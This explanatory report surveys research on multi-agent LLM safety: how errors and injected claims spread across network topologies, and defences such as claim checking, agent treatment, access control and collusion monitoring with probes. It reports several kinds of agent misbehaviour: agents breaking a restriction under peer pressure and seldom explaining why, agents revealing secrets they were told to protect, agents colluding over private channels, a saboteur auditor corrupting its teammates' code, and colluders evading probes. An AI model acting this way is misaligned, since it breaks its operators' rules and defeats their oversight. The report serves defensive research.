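The two rates were fitted to data from 20 trials for each topology. Each trial gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds.

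| Topology | Transmission rate β | Recovery rate δ | Agents reached after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Complete network | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves follow the measurements closely, but β, which is supposed to describe the agents and not the network, is two and a half times as high in the chain as in the complete network. An operator therefore can't measure β in one topology and use it to predict what would happen in another. The recovery rates are an even weaker guide to real mistakes, because a random codeword is neither true nor false, so an agent has nothing to correct. When Xie and colleagues refitted the model to attacks that used false claims, recovery stayed at 0.02 or below, but the fit was much looser.

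They also planted a more natural error, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in teams of three or four agents built with six popular frameworks. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, and in the sixth 89 percent did. Some teams included a reviewer, which didn't reliably stop the spread. The error moved through chains one agent at a time, but in stars it reached all the workers as soon as the central agent accepted it.

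In the two star-shaped frameworks, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error that started at the centre infected 100 percent of agents in both frameworks, while one that started with a worker infected 16 percent in CrewAI and 10 percent in LangGraph. A star therefore protects its workers from each other fairly well, but it depends on the agent in the middle. In the software team, the planner also reads the supplier's messages, which is a poor arrangement. A separate agent with no authority over the coders could read them instead.

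Networks with the same shape can behave very differently. In a further test with deliberate attacks, disguised false claims reached the final result in 98 to 100 percent of LangGraph runs and 32 to 52 percent of CrewAI runs. Both networks are stars, so the difference must come from something else, such as how the central agent chooses what to pass on.

### Checking claims on the existing links

Xie and colleagues tried to lower β by putting a program on the message path. They kept each topology as it was and did not test cutting links as a remedy. The program splits every message into single claims and compares each one with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Confirmed claims pass. Claims that contradict the record go back to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite. Claims that the program can't settle either pass with a warning or go to a further check, depending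 on how strict the operator wants to be.

The table compares two settings of this program with two other defences, averaged over three frameworks and all attacks. Tokens and seconds are averages per usable result.

| Defence | Results free of the false claim | Usable results free of it | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Rules on which agent may act after which | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
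| Claim checking, lightest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim checking, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The rules about which agent may act next come closest to segmentation. They kept the false claim out of three quarters of results, but mostly by stopping the work, since only 16 percent of runs produced anything usable. This is not quite a fair test of segmentation, because the false claims travelled along links that the team needed.

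Claim checking did much better. In the LangGraph star, the lightest setting cut the fitted rate β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that adopted the claim fell from 80 to 18 percent. In some cases, though, claim checking was less effective than the averages suggest. Against one kind of attack on LangGraph, the lightest setting kept only 58 percent of results clean. Blocking was also essential. When the program detected false claims but did not hold them back, 3 percent of results were clean, compared with 2 percent with no defence.

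### Enough links to correct errors, too few to spread them

Agents also use their links to compare answers and catch mistakes. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) works out when a network can have enough links for this but not so many that an error multiplies.

An agent can improve its accuracy by asking its neighbours for their answers and going with the majority. If each agent alone is right 65 percent of the time, asking two neighbours raises its accuracy to 72 percent, and asking four raises it to 76 percent. Each agent needs 16 neighbours to reach 90 percent.

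They then calculate how far an error spreads. If every agent has k neighbours, the average number of further agents to which one mistaken agent passes its error is

R = q · τ · k

where q is the chance that an agent adopts an error it has seen, and τ is the average number of times a link exposes its reader to the error before the sender corrects itself. An error tends to die out if R is below 1. A network therefore works only if k is at least the number needed for accuracy and less than 1 / (q · τ). The table applies this to 32 agents with τ = 0.12.

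| Chance q of adopting an error | Neighbours needed for 90% accuracy | Neighbours at which errors multiply | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 | 50 (impossible with 32 agents) | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 16 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 16 | 12.5 | None |

In the last row, no topology meets both requirements, so the operator has to improve the agents instead. If they checked claims well enough to halve q, 16 to 24 neighbours would meet both requirements. Raising the agents' accuracy would also help. With p = 0.8, four neighbours give 94 percent accuracy, so the workable range in the last row would be 4 to 12.

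This calculation assumes that every extra link adds exposure, as it does when an agent posts to a shared file that everyone reads in full. Niu and colleagues also consider agents that divide a fixed communication budget among their recipients. An agent with more recipients then has less influence on each one, and R is the same for every topology. An operator should therefore find out which case applies before cutting links to slow the spread of errors.

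Falling below the threshold makes a large outbreak less likely but doesn't rule it out. The researchers ran 21,000 computer simulations, without language models, and counted an outbreak whenever at least 7 of the 32 agents adopted the error. With q = 1/3 and 16 neighbours, R was 0.64 and outbreaks occurred in 4.6 percent of runs. With 30 neighbours, R was 1.2 and outbreaks occurred in 19.6 percent.

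The accuracy requirement is the weaker half of the argument because it relies on the agents' answers being independent, which is unrealistic for copies of one model that read the same files. Sixteen neighbours that all miss the same things are little better than one, so each agent would need more neighbours, and there may be no workable range left.

Niu and colleagues also tested real agents, using six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented yes/no tasks. They planted a false answer in one agent and gave each agent 2, 4 or 5 neighbours. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours respectively adopted the false answer. The experiment tests very little, because the prompt stated how reliable each source was. In all 420 decisions the model followed the more reliable source, or answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. Two of the six agents had a private source weaker than the false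 report, so on average a third of neighbours adopted the error, whether there were 2, 4 or 5 of them. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the test checked whether the model follows instructions, not how easily agents mislead each other.

### Treating affected agents

A permanent cut removes useful messages along with harmful ones. It can also come too late, because agents that have already accepted a false claim go on repeating it after the operator has cut off its source. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, therefore distinguish attacking agents, which an outsider controls, from infected agents, which were honest until another agent misled them. Their system works in three stages:

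1. **Detection.** After each round, a trained classifier reads numerical summaries of all the messages and estimates how likely each agent is to be attacking or infected.
2. **Correction by topology.** An infection has to arrive through a link. If the classifier flags an infected agent whose neighbours all look honest, the system either clears that agent or looks again at its neighbours.
3. **Treatment.** The system replaces an attacking agent with a copy of an honest one. It keeps an infected agent but has a model remove the harmful content from its reply. The links stay in place.

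The table gives results for teams of GPT-4o mini agents in randomly linked networks after three rounds. Each cell shows the result with no defence, then with G-Safeguard, which cuts the outgoing links of suspicious agents, and then with INFA-Guard. Attack success here means the share of agents that behave wrongly, and team success means the share of tasks in which most agents got the right answer or resisted the attack.

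| Attack | Attack success (%) | Team success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Injection, common-sense questions | 59.3, 31.7, 23.3 | 41.7, 68.3, 76.7 |
| Injection, exam questions | 41.0, 17.5, 15.0 | 60.0, 81.7, 85.0 |
| Injection, arithmetic | 18.0, 6.7, 6.7 | 81.7, 93.3, 93.3 |
| Misused tools | 67.5, 13.1, 2.1 | 33.3, 88.7, 98.3 |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3, 18.0, 6.1 | 63.3, 83.3, 96.7 |

Treating agents did at least as well as cutting links in every row, and much better against misused tools and poisoned memory. Results were similar with a larger Qwen model, except that another defence did better against misused tools. INFA-Guard used only 7 to 9 percent more tokens than no defence. Without retraining, it also roughly halved attack success in networks of 20 and 50 agents.

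All the team success rates come from runs under attack, so they don't measure the harm false alarms do when there is no attack. For example, a false alarm that replaced an honest coder with a copy of the tester would lose whatever the coder knew. Zhou and colleagues point out that the classifier needs labelled training examples and can't act until it has observed at least one round, by which time an agent may have sent a payment. In the software example, the company can't replace the supplier's agent, so it can only filter that agent's messages or cut the link.

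Cuts can also be temporary and precise. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) record which agent has read which output. After an alert, they stop only the work that the bad data has reached. In one test, a smart-home assistant received a schedule with a corrupted entry and began sending wrong commands to a lamp. A separate automation agent, which never read the schedule, was controlling other devices. Each cell gives the average count for an alert raised before the assistant read the schedule, then for one raised 15 seconds after it had started work.

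| Response to the alert | Wrong lamp commands | Correct answers to users | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 13 | 0, 0 | 13, 10 |
| Block the schedule | 0, 13 | 45, 0 | 13, 10 |
| Stop the assistant's whole team | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 13, 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Airlock | 0, 0 | 9, 0 | 13, 10 |

Blocking the source was clearly the best response when the alert came early, but it achieved nothing when the alert came late, because the assistant had already stored the bad entry in its memory. Airlock stopped the lamp commands in both cases without touching the automation agent, though with the late alert it did no better in this workflow than stopping the team. In the other workflows, Airlock preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than the other methods that let nothing harmful through. Zhan and colleagues take the alert as given and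 assume that agents don't try to evade the record of who read what.

### Enforcing link rules outside the model

An operator can ask a coder in its instructions to ignore the supplier's agent, but a persuasive message may change its mind. A rule is much harder to get around if a separate program enforces it. Ji and colleagues built such a program, SEAgent, on mandatory access control, an approach from operating systems in which the administrator sets the rules and the programs they govern cannot waive them. It works as follows:

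1. The operator labels every agent, tool and database. An agent is either trusted or unverified, and a tool has low, moderate or high sensitivity.
2. During a run, the program draws a graph of who has sent information to whom.
3. Before any tool call goes ahead, the program compares the path that led to it with a list of forbidden patterns.
4. If a pattern matches, the program blocks the call or asks the user, depending on the rule.

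One of SEAgent's rules addresses the confused deputy problem by forbidding any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, no matter how many agents lie between them. If the supplier's agent gets the planner to pass on an order to weaken the login check, the path runs from the supplier's agent through the planner and a coder to the editing tool, so SEAgent blocks the edit. An ordinary permission check would cover only the coder and allow the edit.

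No attack succeeded against SEAgent on two standard tests of prompt injection. On one of them, AgentDojo, 39 percent of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Both tests use single agents, but for attacks passed from one agent to another, Ji and colleagues worked through one example, in which a web-search agent tries to get a smart-lock agent to open a door.

Their figures for task performance need similar care. Success rose from 72 to 74 percent in a simulated travel team of nine agents and from 52 to 63 percent in a simulated mortgage team of five, and the teams used more than 30 percent fewer tokens. But the researchers switched off the labels and rules for this test, so the gains come from the way the system manages memory. Looking up the rules took less than a hundredth of a second per check. The researchers did not measure how much of a team's work the rules would block, and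 it could be a lot. For example, the coders have to read the supplier's description of its refund service to write the refund feature, and the rule above would block the edits the company wants. To allow those edits, the operator would have to lower the tool's rating, trust the supplier's agent or approve each edit by hand.

### Routes, permissions and actions

SEAgent controls actions by looking at where the information came from. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* that an operator has to distinguish between which agents can deliver a message, whose approval an action needs, and which agents can ask a tool to carry it out. In their example, an agent can forward a claim that someone has approved a $100 expense without having the right to approve anything itself. The company's policy might require signatures from any two of three managers, and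 the payment tool can check them before it pays.

The first experiment tested whether the route alone matters by sending the same final message through different arrangements of agents, using four models and 120 tasks. None of the 27 comparisons showed a large effect, defined beforehand as at least 10 percentage points with a margin of error that excludes zero. Smaller effects may still exist, because the experiment was not designed to prove that the routes are equivalent.

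Routes did affect the results when the agents along them could rewrite the message, but the effects were inconsistent. In one set of runs, switching from one arrangement to another cut the rate of wrongly executed actions by 33 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 17 for Claude Sonnet 5, left it unchanged for Nemotron 3 Super, and raised it by 7 for Llama 4 Maverick. None of the large effects recurred in as many as three of the four models.

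This is more consistent with the results of Xie and colleagues than it might seem. In their experiments, the topology determined how many agents saw an error and how often. Zhu and colleagues studied a single agent that receives one message by one route or another, so exposure hardly varied. Together, the results suggest that topology affects safety mainly by changing which agents read which messages, and that the route itself has little effect once the final text is fixed.

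Checks at the tool had a far clearer effect. Zhu and colleagues gave agents requests with invalid approvals. Nemotron attempted the forbidden action in 52 percent of cases and Llama in 54 percent, while GPT-5.4 and Claude almost never did. The tool carried out none of these actions because a program verified the signatures. This result follows from the design, but it means that an operator can use a model that accepts invalid approvals without the payment system accepting them too.

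The check verifies who signed a claim, not whether the claim is true, so two dishonest signers defeat a two-of-three rule. In a test with Llama, every false claim with enough compromised signatures went through. Strict rules can also stop an honest team from acting. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude used a true approval in only 0.8 percent of cases.

### What fewer links cost

Cutting links between agents often reduces accuracy less than one might expect. According to *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026), earlier comparisons found that agents debating over fewer links could reason as well as fully connected ones, or better, with less computing. Much of what agents tell each other is redundant. Beyond some point, though, cuts lower performance. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that AgentPrune,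 which removes unneeded messages, saved tokens with a small loss of accuracy on exam questions, and that average scores fell when another method, AgentDropout, removed more of the network.

Niu and colleagues' majority vote gives a rough idea of the worst case. If agents are right 65 percent of the time and their errors are independent, reducing each agent's neighbours from 16 to 2 lowers accuracy from 90 to 72 percent. When agents share errors, the extra neighbours improve accuracy less, so removing them lowers it less.

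A star saves messages when its central agent summarises updates instead of forwarding each one. Suppose each of the five agents has one update per round for all the others. The complete network delivers 20 messages. In the star, the four workers send 4 messages to the planner. If the planner then sends each worker a single summary, the total is 8. If it sends every update separately, it adds 16 messages and the total is again 20. However, summarising can drop details or introduce errors, and these spread fastest from the planner.

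The star is slower in either case because messages between workers go through the planner. If the planner takes 20 seconds to read and forward each message, 100 messages add about 33 minutes. Messages can also queue at the planner, since all the workers wait for the same agent.

### From a handful of agents to thousands

Most of the teams in these experiments had three to six members, worked for a few rounds and received one planted error. Some results change with team size for purely mathematical reasons. In a two-way star with n workers, ρ(A) is √n. At a recovery rate of 0.3, an error therefore starts to grow once β exceeds 0.15 with 4 workers, or 0.003 with 10,000. A central agent that looks safe in a test with four workers may be dangerous with thousands, unless its influence on each worker shrinks as their number grows.

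Simulations that plant an error also don't measure how often errors start. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 20 ordinary tasks, agents took a forbidden action 0 to 5 percent of the time, depending on the model. When they took over work in which another agent had apparently already begun something forbidden, they continued it 40 to 95 percent of the time. Planting errors reveals this weakness, which tests of isolated agents would miss, but an operator can't tell from the results whether to expect one such case a day or one a year.

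A planted error in a simulation is also unusually easy to track, because the researchers know its wording and origin and count each agent as either holding it or not. In a large deployment, several errors may spread at once, change their wording and leave agents partly convinced. Agents also start and stop other agents during a job, so the final network may differ greatly from the one the operator approved.

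The approved graph may be inaccurate from the start. When Wu and colleagues audited public setups for testing agents, they found paths between runs that were supposed to be separate, and confirmed that information could cross between runs in one default setup. All the calculations above assume the list of links is correct, so an operator who relies on them has to test which agents can reach each other.

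## Tests of auditing agent-to-agent messages

An operator can compare the list of approved links with a record of the traffic. The record covers only logged channels, so it will omit notes in shared folders and program output unless the operator also logs files and tools.

### What to record

Suppose one of the coders switches off a login check at 14:20. To find out why, an investigator needs the following for every message the coder received:

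| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | Planner to first coder | Who could have influenced whom |
| Time | 14:05:12 | Order of events |
| Content | Full text as delivered | What the sender asked for |
| Task | Refund form | Whether the job needed this message |
| What the receiver had already read | Supplier's reply, tester's note | Other possible causes |
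| What the receiver did next | Edited the login file at 14:20 | Whether the message may have had an effect |

If a paraphraser rewrites messages, the log needs both the original and the paraphrased versions. It also has to name the individual agent that sent each message, not a shared service account.

The list of what the receiver had already read is the easiest field to omit, because most programs log each agent separately. Check Point, a security firm that sells controls for AI agents, ran an experiment that shows why the field matters. The firm designed it after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Check Point engineer Viljami Laurmaa, describes an agent on a finance team that was assigned a report. To write it, the agent needed a file from a folder that its instructions told it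 not to open, so it was only permitted to say that it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates. Check Point had scripted all the updates, so it could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

Arguments for breaking the rule made the agent less likely to break it. The agent opened the folder in 33 percent of runs without such arguments, 11 percent when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, and 9 percent when they argued that the benefits outweighed the costs. Reports that teammates had opened the folder had the opposite effect. In the main series, teammates first promised to obey the rule, and some later reported that they had opened the folder, without giving reasons or making requests. The agent broke the rule in 44 percent of runs when no teammate reported this, 74 percent when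 four did and 98 percent when eight did.

In more than 400 violations that followed at least one such reversal, the agent never named a teammate as a reason. About nine times out of ten it gave no explanation, and otherwise it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. The agent may sometimes have been right not to name a teammate. If 44 percent of runs would have ended in a violation anyway, nearly half of the violations in the eight-reversal condition would have happened without the teammates' example. Check Point tested only one model and tuned the task so that the agent started out undecided, so the rates don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

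Agents can be more forthcoming about what they did than about why. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* covers tests by AE Studio in which 43 agents gave away a secret they had been told to protect. Only 8 told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Questioning an agent can therefore help an investigator learn what it did, but the investigator should look elsewhere for the cause. Even a complete log shows only that the coder had read a message, not that the message changed its behaviour. Check Point could show that messages affected behaviour because it compared hundreds of runs. A company that has logged everything its coder read, in order, could do something similar by rerunning the coder with and without the suspicious messages.

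### Keeping agents away from the log

A log that agents can edit is poor evidence. A colluding coder could delete the message that revealed its collusion, and an honest coder could delete messages while clearing old files to save space. An injected instruction could also cause an agent to delete records of what it did.

The safest arrangement is for the server that delivers the messages to write the log. It makes each entry before delivery, uses credentials that no agent holds, and stores the entries on a machine that accepts additions but no changes. It can also give every entry a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

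fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Changing entry 500 changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the operator keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere, anyone can recalculate the chain and see that the result doesn't match the copy. This check can't detect messages sent outside the server or lies in accurately recorded messages.

An agent that does the auditing needs the same separation. A personal blog post, *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, describes informal trials in which one member of a team of agents sabotaged the team's simulations. In one trial, an honest auditor kept a timestamped record of the conflict. In another, the saboteur was the auditor. It had the authority to verify the others' work, and used it to put faulty calculations into all of their programs. We can't tell from one blogger's account how often this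 happens, but the weakness is easy to avoid because an auditor needs to read the coders' work but doesn't need to edit it.

### Measuring collusion by its cost to the team

A reliable log still has to be interpreted, and most monitors start with the text. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, which first appeared in February, compare what agents write with what their choices cost the team. Their agents talk for several rounds and then each choose an action. They do this in three simulated settings: sharing out software tickets, transferring hospital patients and scheduling meetings. Every combination of choices has a known score, so the researchers can calculate

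regret = score of the best joint outcome − score of the actual outcome

and scale the result to lie between 0 and 1. If the best division of the tickets is worth 100 points, the worst is worth 0 and the team gets 88, its regret is 0.12.

Incompetence also causes regret, so a second measure looks at who bears the loss. For each agent, the researchers calculate how many more points it could have had by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. Then

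coalition advantage = average regret of the outsiders − average regret of the suspected group

If the two coders could each have gained 1 more point, and the planner and tester 5 more each, the coders' advantage is 4 points. Separately, GPT-5.4 read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

In the main experiment, two agents had a private channel as well as the public one. Some pairs had ordinary instructions, and others were told to maximise their own combined reward. The table shows how many of 19 models changed compared with runs without a private channel.

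| Instructions | Coalition advantage rose | Message rating rose by at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 | 2 |
| Maximise the pair's reward | 15 | 15 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a private channel, even without being told to. The count of 11 is weak evidence for this. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about a third of the time. Fifteen or more would rise only about 1 percent of the time, so the effect of the instructions is much better established. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

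The messages did not reliably predict the actions. Across the 19 models instructed to favour the pair, the correlation between the rating of the messages and the coalition advantage was −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. Some pairs gained an advantage with messages that looked harmless. Others wrote plans to collude but then mostly made ordinary choices, which the researchers call "collusion on paper".

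They suggest that such plans fail because the colluders coordinate badly, lack the means to carry them out or are blocked by a control. Their other experiments support the first two explanations. In the hospital setting, colluding departments that tried to benefit without harming the overall result had a regret of 0.20 to 0.32. When the group included the agent that distributes shared resources, its members' regret was only 0.02 to 0.08. In the ticket setting, some colluders tried to persuade the rest of the team to leave them the best work. Two of the three tactics could increase the colluders' own regret, by a factor of up to 2.77, because they all went after the same ticket.

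A failed plan is still worth finding, because the same agents may succeed once they have better access. An operator who watches only results can also miss a successful plan. The hospital groups that controlled the resources gained their advantage while overall regret stayed at the level of honest teams, between 0.04 and 0.09, and only a comparison of members with outsiders revealed it.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested auditing, and report that monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims each reduced collusion significantly. Their measure of collusion is hard to use outside a simulation because it requires a score for every possible outcome and a list of suspected agents. The company could perhaps score how its agents divide up tickets, but nobody can calculate the best possible refund feature.

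### Reading activations instead of messages

If neither the text nor the result gives colluders away, an operator may be able to look inside the models. While a model writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it is processing at that moment. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a particular pattern in them. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, used probes on groups of four agents, two of which had instructions to collude. Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three tiers:

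- **Core** has 50 committee decisions from 17 fields such as medicine and finance. The colluders push the vote towards an agreed option. The probes learn from this tier.
- **Transfer** has six other kinds of work, including code review, news writing and the maintenance of a shared knowledge base.
- **Stego** is a card game in which one player secretly passes information to another through ordinary table talk.

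The method works as follows:

1. Record each agent's activations at the end of its message.
2. Calculate a score s = z · d for each agent, where z is its activations and d is the direction that best separated colluders from honest agents in training.
3. Combine the four scores into one number for the group.
4. Raise an alarm if this number exceeds a threshold.

Step 3 can use any of several rules. One takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which assumes that exactly two agents collude. A third measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores.

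Rose and colleagues report results as the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Each cell of the table shows the results for the worst and best of five combination rules.

| Model | Core (familiar) | Transfer (new work) | Stego (hidden signals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.48, 0.88 | 0.99, 1.00 |
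| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97, 1.00 | 0.73, 0.93 | 0.99, 1.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.95, 1.00 | 0.58, 0.86 | 0.76, 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91, 1.00 | 0.56, 0.72 | 0.40, 0.99 |

No rule was best in every case, and an operator has to pick one before knowing how the agents will collude. The rule that scored 0.88 for Qwen on new work scored 0.40 for GPT-OSS on hidden signals, which is worse than guessing.

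Text monitors had the most trouble with the card game. Claude models that read the conversations couldn't tell colluding games from honest ones without examples of the kind of signal to look for. When given examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games. Twenty games are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the best probes did much better.

A detector can score close to 1 and still miss most colluding groups when few false alarms are allowed. When Rose and colleagues let only 1 percent of honest groups trigger the alarm, their best rule caught 38 percent of the colluding groups on new kinds of work. This tier has only 36 honest runs per model, so the 1 percent limit allowed no false alarms in the test, and the real false-alarm rate could be several times higher than 1 percent.

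Probes also require access to every agent's model while it runs. A company has this access if it runs open-weight models on its own machines. Developers have it for their own models, and outside evaluators sometimes get it before a release. A company that rents a closed model over the internet must rely on the provider to run the probes. In the software example, the operator could probe the planner, coders and tester if those agents used open-weight models, but could never probe the supplier's agent.

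### Do probes detect collusion or the order to collude?

In NARCBench, all of the colluding agents and none of the honest ones had received instructions to collude, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions, whatever the agent then did. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instructions but refused. The NARCBench probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, no better than guessing.

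Mohsin and Rahman also found a problem with timing, because the probe is applied to NARCBench's committee runs only after the final vote. By then, a simple rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option scores 0.99 without a probe or a language model. They therefore applied every monitor before the vote and counted all attempts, including failed ones. The table shows how many of 1,000 attempts each monitor caught at a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

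| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| NARCBench probe | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B reading the messages | 10% |
| Classifier that counts words | 20% |
| Mistral Small 24B reading the messages | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices to join or refuse | 45% |
| Probe trained on colluders, refusers and other honest agents | 86% |

The text monitors did badly partly because, in 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued for the agreed option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given the option every member had supported in every round, and it caught only 5 percent of attempts. They treat this as the most that anyone reading the public record could catch, but two of their own text monitors caught far more, presumably by picking up tone and phrasing.

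Even the probe that caught 86 percent relied mostly on the instructions. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly when the models had read the instructions, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers reran the same messages without them. A probe that reacts to the instructions would still help if an outsider slipped an order to collude into the planner's incoming mail, because the company would have no other record that the text was an order. A live version used during the discussion caught 93 percent of attempts, usually in the round when the instructions arrived. But the company can't reliably use it to identify which agents have decided to collude. The probe that comes closest to measuring this decision missed more than half of the attempts.

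In a second task, agents reviewed a faulty program and colluders tried to get it approved, as the two coders might. Probes trained on this task did about as well as those trained on the committee decisions. But when Mohsin and Rahman used a probe trained on one task for the other without adjusting its threshold, the false alarm rate rose from 1 percent to 2.5 percent in one direction and 4 percent in the other. Recalibrating the threshold requires honest traffic from the new task but no examples of collusion. When colluders knew about the probe and were told to evade it, the share it caught fell from 87 to 55 percent, though resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

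Collusion is even harder to detect when agents haven't been instructed to collude. Researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech gave pairs of agents a reward for accurate verdicts on each other's work, and a rule they could follow only by giving up the reward. Rose and colleagues repeated this set-up with Qwen3. Three of their five combination rules did no better than guessing, and the best scored 0.73. A text monitor would have had little evidence to use either, because agents stated their reasons for colluding in only 2 of 229 cases. Yet on the original recordings, Mohsin and Rahman's word counter scored 0.89, while their probe scored 0.50.

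Differences between models probably explain much of this. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, Gemini 3.7 Flash openly negotiated a pact in 90 percent of trials, while in 68 percent of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 both agents broke the rule without a word to each other. A message audit would catch most of the Gemini pacts. The Claude pairs may not have coordinated at all, in which case only checking the work itself would find the violation.

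### Auditing agents with different owners

In August 2026 Ghanem designed a detector for agents like the supplier's, which the company can observe only from outside. It has no measured detection or false alarm rates yet. The figures in the paper's results tables are placeholders that show what the experiment's output should look like.

The design itself is still informative. It combines five kinds of evidence:

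- whether agents' messages predict later outcomes, such as which supplier wins a contract
- whether the pattern disappears when the analyst shuffles the agents' names
- whether the wording differs from that of normal messages
- whether the timing is unusually regular
- whether agents call tools in unusual sequences

Ghanem gives the example of suppliers' agents that take turns winning auctions. Every bid looks reasonable, so a monitor has to compare many auctions to detect the pattern. It can only do this if the log identifies each agent consistently over months, even when the agent's owner replaces the underlying model.

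The detector sets its threshold using runs that the operator knows are honest. It needs about 1,000 of these runs to hold false alarms to 0.1 percent, because with fewer runs the threshold would depend on a single extreme case or on none. A company that has just started working with a supplier won't have that many, and may be unable to confirm that the ones it has are honest. Ghanem's limit on what any outside monitor can detect also applies, however well the company calibrates its monitor.

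### Ten bad messages in a million

Suppose the company's agents exchange a million messages, of which 10 are bad. A monitor catches 95 percent of bad messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones. It then flags

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 bad messages, so 9 or 10
- 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 innocent messages

About one in 1,050 flagged messages is bad, compared with one in 100,000 messages overall, so the monitor is useful. But reading the flagged messages at one minute each would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks.

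The result here depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, as the table shows for a detection rate of 95 percent. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would add, on average, only half a bad message to those flagged.

| False alarm rate | Innocent messages flagged | Flags to read per bad message found |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40,000 | 4,200 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 106 |
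| 0.001% | 10 | 2 |

The 4 percent row corresponds to the worst drift that Mohsin and Rahman measured when they moved a probe to a new task. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attempts. Their best probe caught 86 percent of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1 percent and 70 percent at 0.1 percent. For the probe trained on agents' own choices, the share caught fell from 45 to 24 percent over the same change.

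These probes judge whole conversations, which does little to change how much a reviewer has to read. If the million messages form 10,000 conversations of 100 messages and each bad message is in a different conversation, a 1 percent false alarm rate produces only 100 false alarms, and one flagged conversation in 12 is bad. But the reviewer has to read about 110 conversations, or 11,000 messages, which is roughly as many as before. The messages are easier to judge, though, because they come in context.

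### Sampling and staged review

Reading a random sample avoids the monitor's mistakes but works only for frequent problems. If 1 message in 100 is bad, reading a few hundred is enough to find one. If 10 in a million are bad, a sample of 10,000 has less than a 10 percent chance of including any, and a 95 percent chance would require a sample of about 259,000. Operators can do better by sampling riskier messages more heavily. For example, they could read every message that precedes a change to the payment system and very few about the colour of a button. Nakamura and colleagues' hospital results support this approach, since the agent that controlled shared resources made collusion much more effective.

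In staged review, a second monitor checks the messages flagged by the first before anyone reads them. If the second monitor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it reduces the 10,000 innocent messages to 100 and keeps 9 of the bad ones. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a message that one language model wrongly flags may well be wrongly flagged by another, particularly if both react to words like "secret" or "bypass". If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 5,000 innocent messages remain.

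Staging also saves money. TechRadar gives prices of $0.30 per million tokens of input for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Suppose each message has 500 tokens. Ignoring the cost of the short verdicts, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive model reads every message with the 20 before it | 10.5 billion | $21,000 |
| Cheap model reads every message alone | 500 million | $150 |
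| Expensive model then reads 10,000 flagged messages with the 20 before each | 105 million | $210 |

The two stages together cost $360 instead of $21,000. However, the cheap model sees each message without its context, so it will miss anything that looks suspicious only as part of a sequence, such as the reversals in Check Point's experiment. Laurmaa recommends a review whenever several agents abandon the same restriction within a short time. A simple program could detect these cases by counting such events in the log, without a language model.

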